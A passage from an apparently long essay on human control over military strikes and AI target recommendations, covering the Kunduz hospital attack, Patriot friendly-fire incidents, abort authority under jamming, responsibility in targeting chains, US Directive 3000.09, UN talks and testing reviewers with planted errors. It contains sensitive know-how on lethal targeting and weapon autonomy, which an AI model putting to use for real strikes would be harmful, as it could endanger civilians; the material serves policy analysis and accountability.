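### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130U gunship, an aircraft that circles a target and fires guns from its side, attacked a hospital in Kunduz, northern Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The hospital was run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). The crew could see what they were hitting, but according to *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016), the military investigation found that they and the ground commander believed the gunship was firing on an insurgent-held site about 400 metres away.

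*Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (2016) describes the crew circling for more than an hour before the attack and repeatedly asking the special forces team on the ground to confirm the target. The controller on the ground could not see the building. According to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, the ground commander could not see the hospital or the intended target either. The crew could see the building, but the commander had the authority, and the crew accepted the answer from the ground when it conflicted with what they saw.

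Neither side knew that the target was a hospital, which would have settled the matter. The hospital was on a no-strike list, but nobody put the list into the plan that staff loaded onto the aircraft's computers, according to The Washington Times (2016). An operations officer remembered seeing the hospital's coordinates on a piece of paper at least two days before the attack.

According to the military's timeline, quoted in Red River Radio (2016), the gunship opened fire at about 2:08 a.m. MSF staff began calling American officials at about 2:19, but it was unclear at first who was attacking the hospital. Messages passed through several levels of command before the special forces commander realised what was happening and stopped the attack at about 2:38. The investigators judged several people's steps during this period "inadequate".

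By the military's times, the gunship fired for 30 minutes, 19 of them after the first call at 2:19. An immediate stop at that point would have prevented nearly two-thirds of the firing time. IBTimes UK's *Kunduz bombing* reports that, by MSF's account, the attack ended at around 3:15, which would be 56 minutes after the first call. At 2:52 an official of the NATO mission replied to MSF that he still did not know what had happened, though by the military's times the gunship had stopped 14 minutes earlier.

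MSF later asked who would have been responsible for calling off the Kunduz attack. In artillery, one answer is anyone on the radio net. At Kunduz, the people who knew the building was a hospital were phoning officials elsewhere, who first had to work out whose aircraft it was. It took 19 minutes to find the person to tell, although the gunship could have stopped between shots.

### The Patriot crews

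In Qana and Kunduz, people who knew of the error could not reach the shooter. The crews of Patriot air-defence batteries in the 2003 Iraq war could stop the weapon themselves but did not know that they should.

On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic identification signal. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge reportedly ordered the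 launchers made ready while the system was set to fire automatically, so it fired once they were ready.

The screen showed a missile symbol, and the crews had almost nothing to check it against. Waiting was also dangerous, since a real missile would have killed them or the people they were protecting. Participants in the experiments on automation bias had more information to check and were in no danger, yet some still followed wrong advice.

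Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air-defence systems and examined failures involving four of them, including the Patriot. They found that as machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, leaving them with roles that were "minimal but impossibly complex". They argue that, besides being able to abort, an operator needs to understand how the system makes its decisions, know what is going on around it, and be able to question its output.

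CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) is more favourable to such systems. It points out that the Patriot and the Navy's Aegis can return quickly to human control, and that people made most of the misidentifications behind civilian casualties caused by American forces in Afghanistan. Better software might well have recognised the Tornado, but a quick return to human control in 2003 would have given the decision to people looking at the same wrong symbol.

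### What abort authority needs

These cases suggest that abort authority requires a working link to the weapon or its crew, a current view of the target, enough time, and permission to stop without being punished. The table shows who had each of these. The observer's entries come from the manuals. The last row describes a loitering munition (a weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to attack) with a video link to its operator.

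| Person | Link | View of the target | Time | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery observer adjusting fire | Radio to the FDC | Direct | Before every round | Yes |
| UN peacekeepers at Qana | Radio, then telephone | Direct, from under the shells | Minutes | None; they could only ask |
| Gunship crew at Kunduz | Their own guns, and radio to the ground | Direct, but without knowing it was a hospital | Over an hour before firing | They could question the order, but the ground team confirmed it |
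| Patriot crew | Their own controls | A symbol | About a minute | Yes, at the risk of letting a real missile through |
| Operator of a loitering munition | Radio, if the enemy doesn't jam it | Live video | Until shortly before impact | Depends on the unit |

A howitzer crew cannot control a shell after firing it, but the operator of a loitering munition can watch through its camera and call off the attack during the final dive. If the munition dives at 50 metres a second and the operator needs five seconds to recognise a mistake and act, the operator has to see the problem from at least 250 metres away. A decent camera would show a bus at that distance but might not show a child in a doorway.

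The link can be simple. A U.S. Marine Corps manual for observers describes a ship that was shelling its own Marines until one of them signalled to it with a flag. The signal must go straight to the people firing, and they must act on it before establishing who is to blame. For AI-assisted strikes, armies could give hospitals, aid agencies and peacekeepers a number that reaches an officer with the power to suspend fire in that area. An enemy would try to abuse it, so the officer would need to verify the claim, but could suspend the attack first, as artillery does with "check firing". At Kunduz, a ten-minute pause while somebody read out the hospital's coordinates would have done the Americans very little harm.

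Permission to stop an attack is easy to grant on paper but is perhaps the hardest condition to maintain in practice. A person who halts a sound attack on an enemy launcher may see friendly soldiers die as a result. If the commander then treats the halt as a failure, the next person will hesitate. A unit can check whether people feel free to use their permission by counting how often they stop attacks in exercises, including sound ones. If nobody ever stops a sound attack by mistake, people are probably waiting until they are certain, which is too late when the flight lasts only a minute.

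### When the weapon loses contact

An operator cannot abort an attack if the enemy jams the radio, so the designers have to decide in advance what the weapon will do in that case. If it breaks off the attack, the enemy can defeat every such weapon with a jammer. If it continues, it becomes an autonomous weapon that nobody can correct.

The US Department of Defense faced a version of this choice with LOCAAS, a small flying weapon developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt hidden missile launchers. According to CNAS, it could fly 110 kilometres, search an area of about 160 square kilometres and attack anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but the department never fielded it because senior officials feared it would attack the wrong things, especially over a large area or a long search. A data link would have let people supervise it, but would also have added cost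 and given the enemy a new weakness to exploit.

The US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons required weapons to complete an attack within the time the commander intended and, if they could not, to end it or ask an operator before continuing. It also barred semi-autonomous weapons from choosing targets that no authorised operator had selected. CNAS notes that the directive did not require a person to be able to intervene at every stage, an ability some campaigners regard as essential to meaningful human control.

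The sensible default when a munition loses contact with its operator seems to depend on what the operator had already decided. If the operator had just looked at a rocket launcher and ordered the attack, a munition that continues for its last 20 seconds is much like a shell in flight, which armies have long accepted. If the munition was still searching, nobody has judged any particular target, so it should go somewhere harmless and destroy itself or land. The case is harder if the operator approved a moving vehicle five minutes ago and the munition has since lost sight of it and found what may be the same one. Continuing would rely on software to match the two vehicles, so the munition should stop by default.

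Commanders will object that jamming is now so common that weapons with this default would be useless against a capable enemy. The drawback is real, and it will tempt armies to let weapons keep searching while jammed. But an army that does so can no longer call the operator's abort button a safeguard for those missions. It should judge the weapon as if it had no abort button, and restrict the area, time and kinds of target accordingly.

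### Learning after the strike

Battle damage assessment, the study of what a strike hit and with what effect, is a slower way of correcting fire. It comes too late to save the people at the first target, but it can stop a second attack on the same place and reveal a mistake that would otherwise recur elsewhere. Finding such mistakes matters more with AI, because one faulty rule or database can produce many bad target recommendations before anyone notices.

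The American campaign against Iran struck about 342 targets a day. Suppose that one in 100 rested on the same faulty assumption, for instance that a certain kind of roof marks a weapons store. If assessors found the fault after one day, it would have caused about three wrong strikes, compared with about 24 after a week and 130 after the full 38 days. The delayed and skipped assessments that Ezekannagha describes are therefore a safety problem as well as a gap in the records.

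Assessors also have to establish what was hit. If they are asked only whether the target was destroyed, they will record a success when a picture shows a collapsed building, but the picture does not show whether the building was a barracks or a clinic. That information often has to come from people on the ground, such as relatives, hospital staff, reporters or groups that record civilian deaths, and some armies are quick to dismiss their accounts.

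Artillery's procedure for a lost round would be a good model. A unit that cannot tell what its strike hit should check the data, starting with the original identification, before it attacks more targets chosen in the same way. Clouds, distance and a shortage of analysts make it impossible to assess every strike in a large war, but a random sample would still catch many errors. Properly examining one in ten of those 342 daily strikes would mean assessing about 34 a day. If one strike in 100 rested on the faulty assumption, assessors would have a 29% chance (1 − 0.99^34) of finding at least one such strike on the first day, and about a 91% chance within a week.

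## Assigning responsibility and testing whether a review works

When an army learns it has hit the wrong target, it has to decide who is responsible. Suppose the trucks in the invented mission did belong to a farmers' cooperative, and the shells killed several labourers. In the traditional artillery chain, each person had a separate duty, so an investigator can trace the error back by comparing the gun's settings with the fire commands, the commands with the fire direction center's computation, and the computation with the observer's message.

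### Who answers in an artillery chain

The crew did its job if it set 655 mils as ordered, and so did the fire direction center (FDC) if it plotted the grid it received and computed correctly. That leaves the observer, who reported "troops" because of drab clothing and long crates, and the commander, who decided what observers could call for fire on and whether this one was ready for the job. The investigator might find the observer careless or conclude that most trained observers would have made the same mistake from 2.8 kilometres away.

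Under international law, the state is responsible for what its forces do, whichever soldier made the mistake. The individuals involved in a strike may face retraining, a reprimand, the loss of a command or a trial. Convictions for honest mistakes are rare, because the relevant war crime is intentionally attacking civilians, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough. Commanders can also be guilty if they knew or should have known about a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it.

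After the attack on the Kunduz hospital, which killed 42 people, the US military disciplined 16 people, including a general, but prosecuted none of them. Disciplining that many people fits what went wrong, since the staff who loaded the aircraft's computers, the crew and the ground force all contributed to the mistake. The case also shows that when many people contribute to a fatal mistake, each of them may face few consequences.

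The law judges decision-makers on the information they had at the time. In her second Lieber Institute article, Ezekannagha accepts that this rule protects commanders from hindsight, but she thinks it also obliges them to consider relevant information they could have obtained and used. She asks whether a commander who fails to use an AI system supplied by the army would breach this duty. If so, AI could increase a commander's responsibility.

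### What changes when software finds the target

The table applies the duties in the manuals to five kinds of mistake. The last column is an inference about where responsibility should go, not settled law.

| Mistake | Who answers in the artillery chain | Who should answer when AI recommends the target |
|---|---|---|
| Farm trucks taken for army trucks | The observer, and the commander if training or guidance was poor | The reviewer, if the screen showed enough to catch it; otherwise those who built, tested or approved the system for this use |
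| Wrong location | The observer or the FDC | Whoever was responsible for the coordinates and their conversion |
| Wrong setting on the gun | The crew and its supervisor | The same people |
| Fire into a restricted area | The staff who cleared the mission | The same staff, and whoever maintained the list the software used |
| Excessive harm to civilians | The commander who authorised the attack | The same commander, and whoever approved the software's method of estimating harm |

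The first row, which covers target identification, changes most. The artillery observer identified the target and could explain how, while a reviewer may have approved an identification that came from training data, a sensor setting and a threshold that other people chose months earlier.

A Pentagon official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that responsibility for lawful use lies with "the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. Few people would disagree, since software can't be disciplined, but the statement doesn't specify which person is responsible, and the operator is the easiest one to name.

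Ezekannagha would settle more of this beforehand. She wants commanders to name someone at each level who is responsible for managing the system and its updates, so that the work does not drift to other staff or contractors. She also wants written rules about who may change the no-strike list or how the software estimates civilian harm. Such rules would have been useful at Minab, where people inside the system were unsure which agency was responsible for the school's entry.

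She also argues that operators at the end of the chain must at least be able to change or override the fire commands that a system generates. Otherwise, in her view, the system is in effect deciding whether the attack is lawful, even if a person formally authorises it.

In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, management professor Michael Santoro extends responsibility to the people who design, buy and test AI. He would judge them by the distinctions military justice already draws between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. An engineer who followed sound procedures would be treated differently from one who ignored a known fault. This is fair, but a commander who can reprimand a gunner has no such power over an engineer at a software company. The army would have to write the engineer's duties into the company's contract and keep the test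 records that could show a breach.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the target changes after approval. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that an aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive, and the drones search the area for individual tanks that may have belonged to the formation. If the drones then attack something unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the attack on the formation is responsible. An artillery observer would have had to send a new call for fire once the tanks scattered.

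### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" by analogy with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the system and of the organisations behind it.

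Her 2019 paper on the subject discusses the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, but the light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling. These were serious errors, but the panel had misled them. Elish also discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing because of automation.

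The idea of a moral crumple zone needs some care, because a person can be careless and still carry more than a fair share of the blame. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept misclassifying her, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. This looks like a moral crumple zone, but the driver had also been looking at a phone.

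A reviewer of AI target recommendations could easily end up in this position. In the earlier example, 20 reviewers had 4,000 recommendations in a shift, and at least 343 wrong ones got through because there was no time to investigate them. If one of those leads to a massacre, the file will name the reviewer who approved it. An inquiry that looks only at the file will find that this reviewer never opened the image, and may overlook the commander who set the workload.

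The opposite failure is that nobody takes the blame. The reviewer relied on the software, its developers warned that a person must check every result, and the commander relied on both. An army could avoid both outcomes by asking what each person could see, how much time they had and what they had the power to change, but only if it recorded those things before the strike.

### The case for judgment in each attack

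Some people conclude that an army should ensure proper human judgment in every attack. Others would stop relying on the last person to review an attack and put most of the control earlier, in how the army designs and tests a system and in its rules for which targets the system may attack, where, and for how long.

One argument for judging each attack separately is that planners who decide on Monday that rocket launchers are worth shelling cannot know whether a family will be standing beside one on Thursday. The legal duties to verify a target and to cancel a mistaken attack also depend on circumstances at the time. Finally, a person who decides on a particular attack can explain that decision afterwards, whereas people who set a general rule can always reply that they never meant it to cover that case.

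CNA (2018), a research organisation that does much of its work for the US Navy, used the record of recent wars to challenge this position. Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. Soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter. In the main combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war, friendly fire caused 17% of American casualties. All of these attacks had a human in the loop, so requiring one is not enough to protect civilians.

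That is strong evidence that having a human pull the trigger doesn't guarantee a good decision. It is weaker evidence that last-minute judgment does little good, because casualty figures include only the occasions when people fired. If a patrol wrongly kills one farmer and rightly holds its fire 50 times after a second look, the records will contain the one failure and perhaps none of the 50 successes. Nobody can tell from those records how many civilians would have died without the second look.

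CNA also describes how, from 2009, the international force in Afghanistan moved some of the work to earlier stages. Planners paid more attention to the risk to civilians, and staff studied the normal pattern of life around a target, so that troops had fewer judgments to make under pressure. CNA's analysis suggests that these changes reduced civilian casualties with no apparent harm to the missions. A soldier still decided whether to fire, so the results support doing more preparation but not relying on it alone.

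### The case for control before the attack

Santoro goes further than CNA and argues that in war a last-minute human override is the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's errors. His example is a white van that may hold fighters or be harmless. An operator would judge it by its movements, its timing and how it differs from normal traffic. If those cues are regular enough to guide a person, he argues, engineers can build them into a model. If the situation is too new for a model trained on a lot of data, a tired soldier under pressure is unlikely to do better.

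He also thinks that soldiers should not choose, van by van, how to balance missed threats against dead civilians. A simple formula shows what that choice involves. Let p be the probability that the van is hostile, M the harm from letting a hostile van go, and H the harm from attacking a harmless one. Attacking does less expected harm than waiting only if

p × M > (1 − p) × H, which means p > H / (H + M).

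If planners treat a mistaken attack as nine times as bad as a missed threat, the threshold is 9/10. Santoro is right that a government should choose that ratio openly instead of leaving it to whoever is on shift. The government would be accepting that about one in ten of the vans that only just reach the threshold would be harmless, even with a perfectly calibrated model.

The weakest part of Santoro's argument is his assumption about what the operator knows. He rejects reliance on an operator who has "no more information than the system itself possesses". Artillery observers were valuable because they had information the FDC lacked. A reviewer who can call up another camera, telephone a UN post or ask a patrol whether the van belongs to the local baker also adds evidence. Santoro's argument applies to a reviewer who can only reread the software's data, but much less to one with an independent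 source.

Michael Carey's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Lieber Institute, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal for earlier control. Carey, who heads a group called the American Society for AI, argues that approving each attack requires a communications link, time and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. Jamming cuts the link in a belt about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front, and operators report more attacks than they can properly review. He writes that a person who approves targets in seconds is only making the machine's judgment look like a human decision.

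Under his scheme, a commander chooses a program, which sets the kinds of target a weapon may attack and how much it may do on its own. The commander also divides the map into cells. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a weapon that has passed the right tests may attack by itself for a limited time. In a cell with a hospital, it needs a higher rating or a person in direct control. The weapon carries the map and a clock, so the limits hold even if the enemy jams its radio. When the time runs out, it switches to its most restrictive mode.

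Artillery officers would recognise much of this, because it extends the no-fire areas and other measures that fire support staff already draw on their maps. It also addresses the problem of assigning blame, because every cell has an author and an expiry time. An investigator can ask whether the author classified the cell correctly and whether the weapon's rating was justified.

The difficulty is that civilians move. Suppose a civilian vehicle enters an empty cell once every ten hours on average, at random. The chance that at least one enters during a window of T hours is

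1 − e^(−T/10).

This probability is about 2.5% for a 15-minute window, 9.5% for one hour and 45% for six hours. A commander who opens 100 such cells for an hour should expect civilian vehicles in nine or ten of them. The weapon may well recognise those vehicles and leave them alone, but the civilians' safety then depends on its ability to tell vehicles apart rather than on the map showing the cells as empty.

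Carey acknowledges that keeping the cells accurate as the battle moves is "the real work". He expects AI to become better than people at drafting them, with people deciding which to adopt. The problem of review would then return one stage earlier, when people approve the cells. An officer who approves all 500 proposed cells soon after receiving them has reviewed them no better than the operators Carey criticises.

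The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. CNA still regards human judgment as essential. Santoro would keep operators watching for signs that a whole system is going wrong, such as a sudden rise in the number of trucks it flags, though that would come too late to protect the first truck. Carey accepts that people can approve individual attacks where communication links are good and time allows. The case for giving up on individual review is strongest when a drone is jammed or a radar detection will soon be out of date, and weak for buildings that staff listed before a war, like the school at Minab. An army should not use jammed drones or short-lived detections to excuse poor review of prewar target lists.

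### What American policy requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that people must be broadly involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it by hand or approve each attack. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons.

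The official who spoke to NOTUS said the directive maintains that a human operator has always been in the loop. That may be how US forces operate, but the directive requires less. Congress cannot easily check the practice. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said in NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* that he did not know enough detail to say whether a person always approves strikes.

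The directive requires developers to test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and to test them again after changes such as further machine learning. Senior officials must approve the covered systems before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive this review in urgent cases. Human Rights Watch (2023) still called the revised directive an inadequate response to concerns about ethics and accountability.

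For AI target recommendations, the most important limit of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* is that it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". The Pentagon's best-known rules on human judgment apply to a drone that attacks one target, but they may not cover software like Maven when it only recommends targets to a person, even if it recommends hundreds a day. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

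President Trump ordered an update on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required annual reviews after that. No new version seems to have been published by early December. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, but it doesn't have to tell the public.

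The memorandum makes commanders accountable "at every level of command" in a paragraph about censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. The paragraph does not specify who is to blame for a wrong strike, for example when an AI system recommends a school as a target. The Council on Foreign Relations, introducing an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz, notes that the memorandum leaves accountability with the military chain of command instead of outside regulators.

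A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary, worried that a rushed update would weaken testing (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, whether caused by autonomous weapons or by AI target recommendations. Meanwhile, the Pentagon wants a new command for drones and other unmanned systems to begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

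Several proposals in Congress would go further than the directive:

- In June the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a requirement that commanders be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS points out that the bill does not explain what human judgment would involve.
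- A House draft would make the Pentagon write guidelines for AI that recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions to use force, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports. This would cover decision support directly.
- A bill that three House members introduced in July would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that is not AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

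The third proposal comes closest to restoring the observer's role because it would require separate evidence, not just another signature. Its value would depend on how courts and commanders interpret "non-AI source". An analyst who looks only at the picture the software selected might satisfy the wording while adding very little evidence.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio reports. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision of the directive, told NOTUS he was less worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But he thought Congress could help by writing the human role into law.

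### The UN talks and the search for criteria

International talks have not produced a more exact rule. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, and through a group of government experts since 2017. The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban, which the United States does not support. The UN had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026, but Just Security wrote in July that states had not met the main goals, partly because they disagreed about definitions.

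In September 2025, 42 states told the expert group that its draft text was a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, mentions their joint statement and compares the standards of several allies. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with clear human responsibility. Whether an officer meets these standards depends on what "appropriate" means in a particular case. The US government defends this flexibility by arguing, correctly, that the right amount of judgment differs between weapons and situations, but the flexibility also makes the standard hard to enforce.

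Researchers and campaigners have proposed more detailed criteria for meaningful human control. In 2015 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre asked for an informed and conscious decision, enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and proper testing and training. In 2016 the NGO Article 36 asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, the ability to act and intervene in time, and accountability. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven suggested in 2018 that a system must respond to the reasons people have for acting, and that someone who understands the system must be answerable for the result.

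These criteria overlap a good deal, and most describe conditions for a good decision. An army could meet many of them on paper while its reviewers approved nearly everything. CNA similarly criticizes the UN talks for concentrating on the process of human control rather than on preventing mistaken attacks. An army can apply this idea by measuring how many wrong recommendations a review stops.

### Why the rejection rate proves nothing

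A test of a review can begin with three questions drawn from the criteria: what the reviewer can see besides the software's conclusion, how long the reviewer actually has, and whether the reviewer can refuse and what happens afterwards. The unit should answer these from its records where possible. It can use logs to measure how often reviewers open the original image, how many minutes they spend on it, and how often a superior overturns a rejection.

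Favourable answers show only that a good review is possible. To find out whether the review works, the army also has to know how many errors the reviewers catch. The figure it is most likely to have is the rejection rate, which does not measure this.

Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. One reviewer studies the files and rejects 50, of which 30 are wrong and 20 are right. A second reviewer rejects 50 at random without opening any files.

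| | Reviewer who studies the files | Reviewer who rejects at random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 30 of 100 | About 5 of 100 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 20 of 900 | About 45 of 900 |
| Recommendations approved | 950 | 950 |
| Wrong ones among those approved | 70 (7.4%) | About 95 (10%) |

Both reviewers reject 5% of targets, so in either case a commander could accurately tell a parliamentary committee that "our people turn down one target in twenty". But the reviewer who rejects targets at random leaves the list as unreliable as it was before.

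A useful measure has to compare the share of wrong recommendations a reviewer rejects with the share of right ones. In a set of 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, one reviewer rejects 30% of the wrong ones and 2.2% of the right ones. Another rejects 5% of each, so that review is nominal because it doesn't separate wrong recommendations from right ones. Even the better reviewer approves 70 wrong recommendations. If the army would accept no more than 2% wrong among the approved targets, a reviewer who still rejected 20 right ones would have to catch at least 83 of the 100 wrong ones.

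### Planted errors

In real operations nobody knows in advance which 100 recommendations are wrong. The army can still test its reviewers by planting some errors and counting how many they find.

Airports already test baggage screeners this way. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides whether to stop the bag, and the machine then shows that the object was fictional. Supervisors get a record of how many of these objects each screener catches, and screeners practice on threats they might otherwise never see.

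Planting errors for reviewers to catch matters because people tend to miss what they rarely find. In an experiment published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered, baggage-like images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reviewers of a very accurate targeting system could miss errors for the same reason. Planted errors would make mistakes less rare, so they might improve the review as well as test it.

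Inserted images test only the person at the screen. Airports also send undercover testers through the checkpoint with mock weapons, which tests the machine, the bag search and the pat-down too. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security had got banned items past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. An army would need to plant some errors at the start of the chain, such as an old label in a copy of the target database, to see whether anyone between the analyst and the commander notices.

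Good planted errors would resemble the mistakes that have killed people. One file could show a farm truck under the label "rocket launcher". Another could identify a school as a barracks from a seven-year-old picture, and a third could place the target on a friendly position. Some files should identify the target correctly but leave out a farmhouse beside it.

A planted target must never reach a gun. In baggage screening a system failure might delay a passenger, but here it could kill somebody. The safest place for the test is an exercise, or a copy of the targeting system with no connection to any weapon. If a unit tests reviewers during real planning, the fire-control system should reject every planted file automatically, so that nobody has to remember to remove it. Urgent counterfire is a poor time to plant a file, because reviewing it would take time from a real one.

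Reviewers will learn that some files are false, and may start to assume that any strange one is a test. The unit should reveal each planted file as soon as the reviewer has decided, and treat a rejected real target as seriously as a planted one. It should also include difficult but correct recommendations in the test, so that a reviewer can't get a perfect score by rejecting everything that looks odd.

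### How much a test can reveal

Planting more errors makes the result more precise. If a reviewer catches 6 of 20, the measured rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 15% to 52%. With 30 caught out of 100, the range narrows to between 22% and 40%. Twenty planted errors are still enough to expose a reviewer who approves or rejects blindly, because someone who rejects 5% at random would catch six or more of the 20 only about once in 3,000 tests.

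The same method can estimate how many real errors remain. The programmer Harlan Mills proposed something similar for software in the 1970s, when he suggested planting faults in a program to estimate how many genuine ones the testers had missed. If reviewers catch a share c of the planted errors, and w of the real recommendations they reject turn out to be wrong, then

estimated real errors = w / c.

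In the example, w is 30 and c is 30%, so the estimate is 100 errors, 70 of which are still on the approved list. To know w, someone has to investigate the 50 rejections, which is much easier than investigating all 1,000 recommendations.

The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to catch as the real ones. Suppose there are 100 real errors, and reviewers catch 30 of them but 60% of the planted ones, which are more obvious. The formula then gives 50 real errors in total and 20 remaining, when 70 remain. An army that wanted a flattering result could get one by planting obvious errors. People outside the unit should therefore choose them, ideally from past strikes that went wrong.

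If any army runs such tests on AI target recommendations, it does not seem to have published the results. Publishing the exact rates could help an enemy, but a government could share them in confidence with a parliamentary committee or an independent inspector.

### Using the test to decide who answers

The same planted errors can help to show why reviewers miss things. A unit could give comparable groups of reviewers the same 100 planted errors, mixed with real recommendations, under different conditions. These are invented results:

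| Conditions | Planted errors caught | Errors still missed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal workload and normal screen | 30 | 70 |
| Unlimited time and normal screen | 75 | 25 |
| Unlimited time, original images and a second source | 95 | 5 |

With more time, reviewers would catch 45 of the 70 errors they missed, and the commander who sets the workload should answer for those. Better evidence would let them catch another 20, which are the responsibility of the people who designed or bought the screen. The remaining five may be impossible for any reviewer to catch, or may be due to poor training. The split would differ somewhat if the unit improved the screen before giving reviewers more time, so it is only a rough guide to who is responsible.

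After a real strike on the wrong target, investigators could give the same file to other reviewers without telling them the outcome, using the same screen and allowing the same number of seconds. If nearly all of them reject the strike, the original reviewer should explain why they approved it. If nearly all approve it, punishing the original reviewer would leave the next one just as likely to make the same mistake.
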